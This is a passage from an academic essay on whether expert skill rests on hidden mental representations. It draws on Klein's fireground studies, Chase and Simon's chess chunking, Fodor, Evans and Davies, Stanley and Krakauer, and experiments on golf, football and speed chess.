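One of the rescues shows more clearly what mental simulation involves. A semi-conscious woman was hanging face down from the metal supports of a sign on a motorway overpass, while two firefighters held her arms and legs. Their commander first thought of the standard rescue harness. It straps on from the front, so he imagined turning her over and realised that this would endanger both her and his crew. He imagined attaching it from behind and saw that it would strain her back. He then rejected another type of strap for the same reasons and could not think of a simple way to adapt it. Finally, he thought of the belts firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fasten easily from behind. He imagined using one, then ordered his crew to do so. This took less than a minute, and he considered the options one at a time without comparing them.

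The commander needed an internal model to do this, because he worked out what each action would lead to without trying it. Brooks's advice to use the world as its own model would have been dangerous here, since the commander could only have tested the harness by putting it on the woman. His simulation carried information about harnesses and bodies, which he used to choose, and it could also be wrong. Ladder belts fit sturdy firefighters in thick coats, but the woman was slender and limp. She slipped through the belt and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists.

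So Klein's experts still use representations, even though they don't compare options. Dreyfus could accept much of this. He agreed that experts deliberate when a situation is unfamiliar, as this rescue was, and he could treat the simple matches as smooth coping. He could even say that the officer in the burning house felt a tension when things departed from normal, without having predicted anything. The commander at the laundry-chute fire is harder to fit into this account, because the fire was fairly ordinary and he still expected the flames to be in a certain place, which his crews found to be wrong. Klein and his colleagues did not count how often commanders used mental simulation, so we can't tell from the study how much of the commanders' skill depends on it.

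### Chunks and board recall

Klein's model does not explain how recognition works. William Chase and Herbert Simon had already proposed that a chess master recognises good moves quickly because she has stored a large number of patterns of pieces, which they called chunks. Their explanation competes with Dreyfus's account of how masters choose moves so quickly.

*Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) builds on experiments by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who had found that masters consider better moves than weaker players, but not more of them. Chase and Simon tested a master, a good amateur and a beginner. Each player looked for five seconds at a position from the middle of a real game, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board, and then tried to rebuild it on an empty board. On the first attempt the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur about eight and the beginner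 about four.

Chase and Simon then scattered the same kinds of pieces over the board at random. The master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did even worse than the beginner had done on real positions. The master's advantage therefore depended on arrangements that occur in chess, not simply on a better memory. In a further test, he recognised four of nine positions, but he placed 83% of the pieces correctly in those and 79% in the others, so he wasn't just recalling whole games he had seen before.

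The theory explains these results by a limit on short-term memory, which Chase and Simon thought could hold only about five items. For a beginner, each item is only a piece or two. If a master's items are chunks of four or five pieces each, such as a castled king with the pawns in front of it, then five of them cover more than 20 pieces. Chase and Simon suggested that short-term memory holds only a label for each chunk, which the player uses to retrieve the pieces from long-term memory.

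Chase and Simon timed how players placed pieces to find where one chunk ended and the next began. They also had the players copy a position that stayed in view, and assumed that a player takes in one chunk at each glance. The pieces a player placed between glances were seldom more than two seconds apart, so they treated a longer pause in the memory task as the boundary between two chunks.

One master is very little evidence, but other researchers have repeated the work. *Expert Chess Memory* reports results that closely match the original ones and support the two-second boundary, although its masters used considerably larger chunks. *Five Seconds or Sixty?* challenges the account of short-term memory. It reports that masters can recall several boards shown one after another, and that a distracting task does them little harm. Neither should be possible if everything has to fit into five short-term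 slots. Later versions of the theory add templates, larger structures in long-term memory. Strong players also turned out to have a small advantage on random boards, perhaps because a few familiar patterns occur there by chance.

Board recall is good evidence that masters remember patterns of pieces in detail. But masters only rebuild positions in this experiment, so it doesn't test whether chunks affect which moves they choose. Chase and Simon thought that familiar patterns bring good moves to mind, and that fast, unconscious perception comes to replace slow, conscious reasoning. Psychologists have separately tested how much masters still calculate, by giving them less time to play.

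Chase and Simon describe labels that point to stored contents, whereas Dreyfus denied that experts look anything up. How well players recall chess positions can't settle this disagreement, because a network with no separate record of each pattern might recall them just as well.

### The critical decision method

An interviewer may be able to find the cues by which experts recognise situations, even if the experts have never put them into words. Klein's group turned its fireground interviews into a general technique for this, the critical decision method. In *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, Klein and MacGregor (1988) explain that they ask about unusual incidents because experts handle routine cases automatically and so have little to report about them. The most informative incidents are still ones that the expert handled well because of her experience, since a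 wholly unfamiliar problem reveals how she reasons but not what makes her an expert.

In the critical decision method, an interviewer asks what the expert saw, heard and expected at a particular moment, and what a less experienced person would have missed. MYCIN's builders, by contrast, had asked physicians for rules. Klein's interviewers tried to avoid questions such as "why did you do that?" because they can lead people to invent a reason.

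The best-known application is a study of nurses by Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter, which Kahneman and Klein describe in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could sometimes tell that a baby was developing sepsis, a life-threatening infection, before blood tests showed it. At first they could not say how. The researchers took them through specific cases and identified cues and patterns, some of which had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Crandall and another colleague confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital and used them to create a training programme.

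Polanyi would probably have counted the nurses' knowledge as tacit, yet they could put a useful part of it into words when asked the right questions. But the nurses were recalling babies they now knew had been ill, which could make a vague sign seem more telling than it was. Agreement from nurses elsewhere doesn't remove the problem, because they may share the same beliefs. A stronger test would be to record the signs before anyone knows which babies are ill, and to include babies who turn out to be healthy. Even a correct list of cues may leave out how much weight a nurse gives to each.

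Klein and MacGregor acknowledge several weaknesses in their interview method. Vivid and recent events are easier to remember, and an interviewer's framework can shape what an expert recalls. They also lack the control researchers have when they ask people to think aloud while solving a set problem.

Some cues are hard to pass on even after an expert has named them. One fire commander ordered his men off a factory roof because it felt spongy, and he was right that the fire was burning below it. The rule "get off a spongy roof" is explicit, but every roof can feel spongy to inexperienced firefighters. They learn the difference only by walking on both spongy and solid roofs, much as Polanyi's medical student had to learn at the bedside.

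### When intuition deserves trust

The fireground study examined how officers decided, not whether they decided well, and it found some errors of judgement. Decisions made quickly by recognition can be wrong. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent his career studying such mistakes. As a young man in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he went on feeling just as sure.

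Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about intuition but found that they mostly agreed. They adopted Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition", in which a cue gives the expert access to something stored in memory. They concluded that skilled intuition can develop only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain cues that reliably indicate what will happen next, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

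Firefighting and nursing meet these conditions fairly well. A building usually gives some sign before it collapses, and the firefighter soon finds out if he was wrong. Picking individual stocks doesn't meet them, because any reliable public sign that a stock will rise would already have raised its price. Long-term political forecasting doesn't either. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the experts he studied did no better at it than ordinary newspaper readers. An environment can be regular and still uncertain. Good poker players, for example, lose many hands, but their skill improves their chances.

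Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often predicted correctly which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked each suspicion by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

These conditions are more useful than a general verdict for or against intuition, but they aren't always easy to apply. If we judged an environment regular only because experts do well in it, the first condition would explain nothing. We need independent evidence, such as whether a statistical formula can predict outcomes from the information the experts have. In a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, formulas were more accurate than professionals in 63, about equal in 65 and less accurate in eight. Kahneman and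 Klein think formulas do better largely because they apply weak cues consistently, while people judge the same case differently on different days. In one study, formulas fitted to clinicians' own past judgements were almost always more accurate on new cases than the clinicians were.

Professionals may also meet the conditions for one part of their work but not for another. An analyst may be good at judging whether a company will sell its products but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. The analyst will find it hard to notice because both judgements come to mind in the same way and can feel equally certain.

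This is why confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound. People tend to feel confident when the information they have fits together, even if there is little of it or it is unreliable. An intuition that comes from real skill feels no different from a bad guess. Kahneman and Klein think experts can often tell when a situation is unfamiliar, as the officers at the pumping station could. But experts are much worse at judging where their own intuitions come from.

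## The case that skill rests on hidden representations

Many philosophers and cognitive scientists think stored knowledge produces experts' intuitions, even if experts often can't tell where those intuitions come from. On their view, parts of an expert's mind represent a great deal about her task and guide what she does, but she can't observe these parts at work and so can't report what they contain.

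### Fodor's little man

The philosopher Jerry Fodor opens *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation* (1968) with a deliberately silly theory of how people tie their shoes. A little man lives in the head and keeps a library. When someone wants to tie her shoes, he takes down a volume called *Tying One's Shoes*. He reads the first instruction, which is to take the left free end of the lace in the left hand, and presses the button with that label. The button sets off wheels, levers and hydraulic mechanisms that make her left hand close on the lace. He follows the remaining instructions in the same way until he reads the word "end", and then he puts the book back.

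An obvious objection is that the little man himself is unexplained. Fodor replies that the instructions explain the skill. The little man only stands in for mechanisms that apply information about how to tie shoes, which psychologists have yet to describe. They could start describing these mechanisms by dividing up his job. In one version, he calls a shop foreman in charge of grasping shoelaces, who supervises workers with smaller tasks, such as searching for traces of a shoelace or bending the fingers of the left hand.

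The story also contains an answer to Ryle's regress, the argument that consulting a rule well would itself require an earlier consultation. The little man reads instructions, but once he presses the button, the wheels and levers close the hand mechanically, so the series of consultations ends. Fodor later made the same point about computers in *The Language of Thought* (1975). A computer needs no second program to explain how to follow the first, because engineers have built its circuits so that each basic instruction triggers the right operation.

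In Ryle's defense, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that anyone who brings mental representations into this dispute begs the question against him. This would be fair if Fodor had offered the little man as proof that people have such instructions. But Fodor was answering the regress argument, which was meant to show that people couldn't have them, and one coherent mechanism is enough to answer it.

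To avoid another regress, Fodor conceded a point to Ryle. If speaking Latin and speaking Latin well required separate sets of instructions, speaking it well well would require a third, and so on. Fodor concluded that fluent and halting speakers use the same instructions, and that people come to speak Latin well by practising. So shared instructions can't explain the difference between Ryle's clever chess player and the stupid one. Practice must improve the mechanisms that carry out the instructions, about which Fodor said little.

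He also didn't think it mattered that people can't recite the pamphlet. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* (Stanley and Krakauer, 2013) quotes him pointing out that dogs, cats and children who can't yet talk know how to do all sorts of things they can't explain. Explaining is a separate skill that requires language.

### Tacit knowledge of grammar

Stich and Nichols describe Fodor's paper as perhaps the earliest philosophical account of explanation by tacit knowledge, but linguists were already giving such explanations. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky argued that all speakers of a language have internalised its grammar, though they may be unable to become aware of its rules and may describe them wrongly. English speakers understand at once that "John is eager to please" means that John wants to please others, and that "John is easy to please" means that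 others can easily please him, but few could state a rule that explains the difference. Chomsky thought an internal grammar was needed to explain how people can understand an endless number of sentences they have never heard.

It is not obvious how much speakers must know for this to be true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* describes some alternatives that the philosopher Stephen Stich distinguished in 1971. Speakers might know facts about particular sentences, for example that "Mary had a little lamb" is ambiguous, since Mary may have owned the lamb or eaten it. Or they might know a whole theory of their language, from which such facts follow. We can check the first kind of knowledge by asking people, but hardly anyone who isn't a linguist could state the theory.

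The philosopher W. V. Quine raised the main difficulty in 1970, which is that two different sets of rules can allow exactly the same sentences. A speaker's behaviour then fits both sets, and she can't say which one guides her, so it is unclear what would make one rather than the other the right description of her. The same problem applies to Fodor's pamphlet, because two pamphlets could break the task into different steps and still produce the same bow.

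### A language with a hundred sentences

In 1981, Gareth Evans proposed a way to tell such descriptions apart, and Martin Davies refined it in 1987. They used a toy language with ten names and ten predicates. The name *a* refers to John and *b* to Harry, while *F* means "is bald" and *G* means "is happy". Each of the language's 100 sentences joins one predicate to one name, so *Fa* means John is bald.

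One speaker might have 100 separate dispositions, each linking a single sentence to its meaning. Another might have 21 rules. Ten give the meanings of the names, ten give the meanings of the predicates, and the last combines them: a sentence is true if its predicate applies to whatever its name refers to. Both speakers understand every sentence in the same way, and no vocabulary test could tell them apart.

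An injury could tell the two speakers apart. If the speaker with 21 rules loses the one for *a*, she can no longer understand any of the ten sentences about John, but she still understands the other 90. The speaker with 100 dispositions can lose the one for "John is bald" and still understand "John is happy". The two also learn differently. If we add an eleventh name and teach both speakers one sentence that contains it, the speaker with rules can also understand the name with the other nine predicates, while the speaker with dispositions has nine more sentences to learn.

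Evans suggested that crediting someone with tacit knowledge of the rules means crediting her with a disposition for each word. He meant this as a causal claim, that a single state in her must help to explain why she understands each of the ten sentences containing *a*. Davies generalized the requirement. Wherever the theory uses one rule to derive several results, one state in the speaker must play a corresponding part in producing all of them.

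This is precise enough to distinguish 21 rules from 20. A speaker needs no separate combining rule if each predicate's rule includes the combining, for example "*F* with a name is true if whatever the name refers to is bald". But if she does have a separate rule, a single injury could take away all 100 sentences and leave her knowledge of each word intact, which no single loss could do if she had only the 20.

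Researchers only need to find out which sentences the speaker understands before and after an injury or a lesson. She doesn't have to explain how she understands them, and it doesn't matter if her own theory is wrong. This answers Quine's objection in principle, though real injuries seldom take away a speaker's understanding of just one name.

We could use the same test on a cyclist who has to handle ten angles of lean at each of ten speeds. She might have learned 100 separate responses, or she might have one set of states for lean and another for speed, which something in her combines as Polanyi's formula does. If practising at a new speed with a slight lean also improves her steering at that speed when the bicycle leans a lot, the responses are probably not separate.

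Dreyfus's account of expertise seems to be the version with separate responses. He and his brother wrote that the expert is "discriminating thousands of special cases". If the cases were separate, a driver who skidded on wet leaves at one bend would have to learn about leaves again at the next. I expect one skid would make most drivers more careful at both. But Dreyfus can answer that his neural networks don't keep the cases apart either, since every example changes the same weights. Damage to such a network may make it slightly worse at many sentences without making it lose any ten of them completely, so the test may be only partly conclusive. Researchers have since had to adapt the test for language models, which learn in this way.

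A more basic objection is that the test can find structure where there is no content. If a fuse blows and the lights go out in ten rooms, the lights all depended on the fuse, but the fuse didn't represent the rooms. Similarly, if a speaker loses ten sentences together, the sentences must have depended on some shared part of the speaker, but the loss doesn't settle whether that part was about John.

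Evans himself denied that such states are beliefs. Someone who believes that a food is poisonous can avoid it, warn his children about it or feed it to an enemy, while a rat that has learned to avoid the food can only avoid it. Stich called states of this limited kind "subdoxastic", meaning below the level of belief. They may still be representations, much like the nonconceptual ones that Webber thought Dreyfus had overlooked.

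The earlier error test would help here. Suppose researchers altered the speaker's state for *a* instead of destroying it, and she began to take all ten sentences to be about Harry. She would be making ten mistakes, which we could predict from what the state normally stands for. Altering a fuse would not produce mistakes that we could predict in this way. Evans and Davies's test is therefore best used to find candidate representations, which still have to pass the other tests.

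### Knowing how as knowing a fact

In *Knowing How* (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended the opposing view with a different argument, based on the grammar of English sentences about knowledge. Hannah knows where to buy milk if there is some place where she knows she could buy milk. She knows whom to ask if there is some person she knows she could ask. They argued that "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle" has the same form, and is true if there is some way of riding a bicycle that Hannah knows is a way for her to ride one. They concluded that knowing how is a kind of knowing that, or knowledge of a fact.

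Philosophers call this position intellectualism. Stanley later wrote that when you learned to swim, "what happened is that you learned some facts about swimming". *A Cognitive Perspective on Knowledge How* quotes him to argue that the position is neuropsychologically implausible.

An obvious problem is that someone can know the relevant fact and still lack the skill. Suppose Hannah can't ride a bicycle, and a friend points at a passing cyclist and says, "That's a way for you to do it." The friend is right and Hannah believes him, so she now knows the relevant fact, but she would still fall off. Rusu (2025) makes the same point about football in *Practical Modes of Presentation*: you can know that you should kick the ball in a certain way without knowing how to score.

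Stanley and Williamson answered that Hannah must know the fact under a practical mode of presentation, meaning a practical way of thinking about it. They compare her case to that of a man who mistakes a mirror for a window and sees someone whose trousers are on fire. He believes that *that man's* trousers are burning. When he realises that they are his own, he thinks about the same trousers in a new way and acts very differently. Similarly, Hannah and the cyclist may know the same fact about the same way of riding, but only the cyclist thinks of it in the practical way that guides action.

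The mirror example shows that how someone thinks of a fact can affect what he does, but it doesn't tell us what the practical way of thinking is. If thinking of riding practically just is being able to ride, then knowing how still differs from knowing that by requiring an ability, and Stanley and Williamson have only renamed the difference. If it is something else, they need to explain what Hannah is missing. They can't easily say that it is the ability, because they also argue that people can know how to do things they are unable to do. They mention a ski instructor who knows how to perform a stunt but can't perform it herself. The example is awkward for Ryle, who treated knowing how as an ability, but also for Stanley and Williamson, who have to explain why the instructor has the practical way of thinking about the stunt when Hannah, who is likewise unable to ride, lacks it about riding.

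Rusu names the philosopher Stephen Schiffer as the best-known critic of these modes of presentation. Noë (2005) says in *Against intellectualism* that Stanley and Williamson give no reason to take their proposal seriously. Some critics also distrust the appeal to English, because a French speaker says *elle sait nager*, literally "she knows to swim", with no word for "how".

Even if Stanley and Williamson are right about what Hannah knows, their conclusion leaves open what is inside her head. Much depends on what knowing a fact requires. Stanley and Krakauer approvingly quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who holds that it means having information and being able to use it to guide one's actions. By that standard, a tennis player who adjusts her swing to the bounce of the ball has factual knowledge almost automatically. Dreyfus could grant this and still deny that she has a goal in mind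 or a description of the stroke in her brain.

### H.M. and the mirror

Stanley and the neuroscientist John Krakauer defend the more modest claim that motor skills such as tennis and archery depend on knowledge of facts, without claiming that they consist of nothing else. They had to explain away the case of H.M., one of the most famous patients in neuroscience.

After surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy, a man known as H.M. forgot events soon after they happened. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror, which is hard at first because the hand seems to go the wrong way. H.M. improved over three days, although each day he had no memory of having done the task before. Many neuroscientists concluded that the brain has one memory system for facts and another, procedural one for skills.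 In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *planning knowledge and motor skill*, Krakauer says the finding made skill learning synonymous with procedural memory, which reinforced the idea of the "dumb jock" who doesn't have to think very much.

Stanley and Krakauer point out that someone told H.M. what to do every time. He used the instructions while drawing, though he later forgot them. They also cite a 2010 experiment by Shumita Roy and Norman Park, who gave patients with amnesia unfamiliar tools whose purpose nobody could guess by looking. The patients' movements improved from day to day, but only if the experimenters explained the tools again each day. Someone who had to be told before every match what a racket is and what the point of the game is would not be very skilled at tennis.

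On this view, a skill combines choosing the right action, which takes knowledge, with motor acuity, which is how smoothly and consistently a person carries out that action. Stanley and Krakauer compare motor acuity to the ability to judge the angle of a line, which improves with practice. In one experiment, participants got better at detecting movement after training on movement too faint for them to notice. Stanley and Krakauer say that H.M. improved his acuity but never acquired the skill.

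Stanley and Krakauer support this division with Aristotle's observation that skilled people can make mistakes on purpose. Ryle's example was a clown who trips as clumsy people do, but at the right moment and without hurting himself. By contrast, someone who sees that three lines are level can't decide to see them as crooked. In their view, skilled people have this control because they know what they could do to begin. An archer, for example, knows that she could start by fitting an arrow to the bow.

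The archer needn't be able to say so. Stanley's example is a punch-drunk boxer who is good at fighting left-handers but can't describe how he does it. He can still swing his fists and say, "This is how you fight a southpaw." If that counts as putting his knowledge into words, then a great deal of supposedly inexpressible skill can be put into words. If it doesn't, then plenty of ordinary factual knowledge can't be either, such as knowing, when you see a strange object partly behind a screen, that *this* is partly hidden. The argument shows that people may know facts they can't fully state. It doesn't refute Polanyi's definition, though, because the boxer's words are no use to anyone who can't see his fists.

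H.M. is weak evidence for either side. He needed instructions at the start of each session, but his improvement lasted from one day to the next without his remembering them. Whether he had acquired a skill depends on whether the word "skill" covers knowing what the task is. Dreyfus had no need to deny the facts that Stanley and Krakauer are surest of, such as that an archer has to fit the arrow to the bow. H.M.'s star tracing offers little evidence about their more interesting claim, that athletes go on using knowledge during play, as when a tennis player switches to a drop shot because of where her opponent is standing.

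Another patient, L.S.J., gives them some support. Neuroscience News' *How a Woman With Amnesia Defies Conventional Wisdom About Memory* describes a study of her knowledge of art, music, flying and driving, all of which she was skilled at before her illness. She had lost many facts, such as which artist had painted a famous picture, but had kept facts relevant to practicing these skills. This suggests that memory for facts and memory for skills are less separate than the usual division implies. It doesn't show that her skills depended on the facts she kept, and those facts were not hidden knowledge, since she could still state them.

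Better evidence for hidden representations comes from the part of skill that Stanley and Krakauer say is not knowledge. In 2006, Pietro Mazzoni and Krakauer asked people to move a cursor to a target on a screen, then rotated the cursor's path by 45° so that it missed. They told the participants to aim at the neighbouring target instead, which cancelled the rotation exactly. This worked immediately, but as the participants continued, the cursor drifted away from the original target. They were adapting to the rotation without meaning to, even though the strategy had already corrected for it.

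The usual explanation is that the brain predicts where the cursor will go and adjusts later movements when the prediction is wrong. This prediction carries information about how hand movements affect the cursor, the brain uses it to guide the hand, and it can be mistaken. It therefore passes all three tests for a representation, although the participants were unaware of it and it made them worse at the task. A skill may contain representations that are not knowledge of facts in Stanley and Krakauer's sense, so the claim that skill involves representations and the claim that it involves such knowledge need separate evidence.

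### Hutto and Myin's denial

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin would reject that interpretation. In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), they argue that basic minds have no content, and they count skilled movement and much of perception as basic. In their sense, a state has content if it specifies that things are a certain way, and so can be true or false, accurate or inaccurate.

Cognitive scientists usually try to explain content in terms of information. Hutto and Myin object that information is only correlation, and that a tree's rings correlate with its age without representing it. They think nobody has explained what must be added to correlation to produce content, and they call this the hard problem of content. In their view, content arose with language and shared practices of using symbols. They hold that other animals, and people exercising basic skills, respond to things in ways that evolution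 and experience have shaped, without representing them.

Philosophers such as Shea answer that what's missing is how a system uses the correlation. Hutto and Myin reply that this explains what a response is for but doesn't give it content. A frog's tongue is for catching food, but it doesn't follow that something in the frog represents the target as food, rather than as a fly or a small, dark, moving thing.

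They are right that it may be impossible to choose among these descriptions. I don't think this rules out representation, because we can often say roughly what a state is about and predict particular mistakes from it. If the cells that track a rat's position are wrong, we can work out which way it will set off. Hutto and Myin can accept the prediction and say that the rat's cells are merely out of step with its surroundings. They would then expect the same result as Shea from any experiment that alters the cells, but disagree with him about whether to call what the cells carry "content".

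## Whether experts think while they act

It is easier to test whether conscious thought helps or harms an expert than whether her brain contains anything with content. Dreyfus predicts that thought interrupts expert action, because an expert who consults rules or watches her own movements falls back to an earlier stage of learning. His critics predict that thought often supports expert action, especially when the task is hard. Both could be right if they mean different kinds of thought, so it matters what the people in each experiment were thinking about.

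### Putting and dribbling

Polanyi's pianist, who freezes when she concentrates on her fingers, has counterparts in sport. In *When Paying Attention Becomes Counterproductive*, Beilock, Carr and colleagues (2002) tested 21 student golfers who had either played for a high-school team for at least two years or had a handicap below 8. The golfers putted at a square of tape on an indoor green from 1.2 to 1.5 metres away. After 20 practice putts, each took 20 putts while listening for a particular tone in a recording, and another 20 while attending to the swing and saying "stop" at the exact moment the club finished its follow-through. Some did the listening task first and others the swing task.

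On average, the ball stopped 13.7 cm from the target when the golfers were listening for tones and 19.4 cm away when they were attending to the swing. Cohen's *d*, the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, was 1.26, and psychologists usually count 0.8 as large. The average during practice was 15.1 cm, so listening for tones did no measurable harm. The slight improvement could be due to chance, or to warming up, since practice always came first.

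In a second experiment, ten experienced footballers and ten novices, all right-footed, dribbled a ball through a slalom of six cones. In one condition they listened for the word "thorn". In the other they kept track of which side of the foot was touching the ball, and reported it when they heard a tone. Their average times, in seconds, were:

| | Practice | Listening for a word | Attending to the foot |
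|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, right foot | 6.85 | 6.55 | 8.38 |
| Experienced, left foot | 7.93 | 8.21 | 7.01 |
| Novice, right foot | 10.26 | 9.70 | 8.81 |
| Novice, left foot | 11.02 | 10.47 | 9.30 |

With the right foot, the experienced players were much slower when they attended to the foot than when they listened for the word (*d* = 1.62). With the left foot, they were faster when they attended to the foot (*d* = 1.25), and they beat their own right-footed time. They did the same extra task with both feet, so they can't have slowed down merely because the task was a burden. It seems that attention to a movement harms it only once the movement is well practised, as Dreyfus would expect. But each group had only ten players, and each player made only two runs per foot in each condition.

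In the experiments, players also had to attend to details they have little reason to monitor. A golfer has little use for knowing when the club stops, because the ball has left it by then. A footballer in a match doesn't need to know which side of her foot last touched the ball, but she does need to know where the defenders are. The experiments are good evidence that watching the mechanics of a practised movement can spoil it, but they didn't test whether thinking about the slope of the green or the next pass helps.

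In *From attentional control to attentional spillover*, Beilock and Gray (2012) found a similar effect with a different task. Golfers heard a sound during the stroke and judged whether it came nearer the start or the end of the part of the swing they were in. Experts again putted least accurately when they had to attend to the swing. This makes the finding more credible, but the replication is not fully independent because Sian Beilock led both studies.

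Kristin Flegal and Michael Anderson tested whether describing a putting stroke affects later putts. Eighty golfers learned an unfamiliar putt, then spent a few minutes either describing what they had learned or doing an unrelated task (The University Record, *Overthinking and motor skills*). They then had to relearn the putt to the original standard of three successes in a row (Medical Xpress, *Putting off the perfect putt?*, 2009). Among the more skilled golfers, those who had described the putt needed about twice as many attempts as those who had not. Describing it had no significant effect on the less skilled golfers.

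The more skilled golfers in this study were only intermediate players, and they described their movements between putts rather than while putting. Flegal and Anderson suggest that describing a movement interferes with memory for it. In the University of St Andrews' *Putting off the perfect putt?*, Anderson adds that professionals who are used to talking about their skill might suffer less. If so, the harm comes from a lack of practice at thinking about technique, and experts could learn to do it without playing worse.

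### Montero and meshed control

In her book *Thought in Action*, the philosopher and former ballet dancer Barbara Montero argues against the principle that experts should "just do it". According to Times Higher Education, she holds that skilled performers do and should plan, predict, deliberate, monitor what they are doing, and try. Part of her argument is that experts want to keep improving, and according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she treats conscious mental processes as central to this aim. A dancer, for instance, could hardly decide to turn differently if she never noticed how she was turning.

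Times Higher Education objects that Montero relies mostly on anecdote and assertion, including her own experience of dancing. The complaint is fair, though Dreyfus often relied on the same kind of evidence. Montero's list is also very broad, and Dreyfus could accept parts of it, such as the claim that a tennis player is trying to win.

Wayne Christensen, John Sutton and Doris McIlwain make a more specific proposal, which they call meshed control. On their account, automatic processes largely carry out a skilled action, while attention works alongside them to handle strategy and adjust the action when conditions change. A footballer controls the ball largely automatically while she watches a defender and decides to go left. When the pitch turns muddy or a second defender arrives, she has more to think about, even though she is no less expert.

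The meshed account can explain Beilock's results as well as Dreyfus's can. If execution is automatic, attending to the side of the foot interferes with a movement that was going well and takes attention away from where it is useful. The two accounts differ about what happens when a task gets harder. On the meshed account, experts should then think more, mostly about the situation rather than their limbs.

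*Cognitive Mediation of Putting* gives some support for this. Golfers said their thoughts aloud as they putted, and the more skilled golfers voiced more thoughts than the less skilled ones. Both groups voiced more on difficult putts, such as long ones or stressful ones from a new position. They did not differ significantly in how many thoughts they had about the mechanics of the movement, so the more skilled golfers seem to plan and analyze more without paying more attention to their limbs. The study doesn't show that the extra thoughts improved the putts, and golfers can do much of their thinking before the club moves.

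Dreyfus replied to such examples that skiers stop performing as experts when they examine the snow or deliberately adjust their posture. If he means this as a definition, no experiment could refute it, but we also learn nothing from it about how the best skiers get down a mountain. His claim is worth testing only if we identify experts by their results.

### Chess against the clock

Chess is a better test because a player's rating measures her skill, a clock limits her thinking time, and a computer can grade her moves. Dreyfus claimed that grandmasters can play at five to ten seconds a move without any serious loss of quality, and he thought they had no time to analyse at that speed.

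He and his brother supported this with a demonstration by Julio Kaplan, an international master. Kaplan played at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master while adding numbers he heard at about one a second. They reported that he "more than held his own" over a series of games, though the adding occupied his analytical mind almost completely.

This is impressive but hard to interpret. The opponent also had only five seconds a move, so the games don't show how much either man's play deteriorated. The brothers needed to compare Kaplan's moves with his moves when he wasn't adding, and with his moves at normal speed. Adding numbers may also interfere less with picturing a chessboard than with other kinds of thinking.

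Roberta Calderwood, Gary Klein and Beth Crandall made a more direct comparison in 1988, between moves in speed games and normal games. According to Gobet, in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, they considered the loss of quality small and took this as support for the importance of recognition. But two grandmasters had rated the moves by eye, and their ratings did not distinguish masters from class B players (ordinary club players), even at normal speed. Ratings that missed such a large difference in skill could easily have missed a drop in the quality of the masters' moves in speed games.

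In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996), Gobet and Herbert Simon studied the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who sometimes played four to eight members of a national team at once. They reported that he performed only slightly below his normal rating, although he had far less time for each move. How slight this was depends on the standard of comparison. In *The effects of time pressure on chess skill* (2007), van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas point out that a drop of 100 rating points would have taken Kasparov from first in the world to about tenth.

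#### Ratings and blunders

In *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (2004), the psychologist Bruce Burns analysed results from blitz tournaments, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game, less than 5% of the usual time. Performance in blitz accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' ratings, a correlation of 0.9, so the players who are best at slow chess are mostly also the best at fast chess.

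The correlation is good evidence that fast processes matter, but it cannot show how much worse the players become. If every player became much worse by the same amount, the correlation would still be perfect. Fast and slow abilities may also be correlated because the same people practise both.

Van Harreveld and colleagues concluded that slow thinking is at least as important to strong chess players as to weak ones. In games from an internet chess server and from world championship matches, they found that the difference in skill between two players predicted the result less well when the players had less time. Burns had also found that blitz evens out differences in skill, but he reported that this effect is smaller among stronger players, which fits Dreyfus's view better.

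Gobet describes a study in which Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst compared leading grandmasters' rapid games at six editions of a tournament in Monaco with classical games between the same players. A computer flagged a move as a blunder if it was worse than the best move by at least the value of one and a half pawns. The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in classical games, with about three minutes a move, and 6.85 in rapid games, with less than 30 seconds a move.

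Chabris and Hearst called the difference substantial, while Gobet thought it surprisingly small. Over games of 40 moves, it means a grandmaster blunders about once in five games with plenty of time, and about once in three and a half games with a sixth as much. Gobet argues that if skill depended mainly on searching through possible moves, cutting the time this much should have led to more blunders than it did. He also admits that the computer caught only gross mistakes, while grandmasters often lose by accumulating small ones. Players can also calculate a good deal in 30 seconds, so these games don't test Dreyfus's claim about five to ten seconds.

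#### First moves and considered moves

In *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making*, Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012) compared players' first ideas with their final choices on tactical problems, giving them up to five minutes for each problem. The experts' first moves were better than those of weaker players, as Dreyfus would expect. But the experts also tended to improve on their first moves by thinking, so deliberation was part of what made them good. If anything, the comparison understates the value of thinking, because the players had already studied the position before they proposed a first move.

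Medvegy and colleagues, in *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022), obtained a result closer to Dreyfus's prediction. They tested 34 players in three groups and found that weaker players suffered most from time pressure in tactical positions. Time pressure made no difference to the quality of the grandmasters' moves. However, each group had only about ten players, so the study could have missed a small drop in the quality of their moves.

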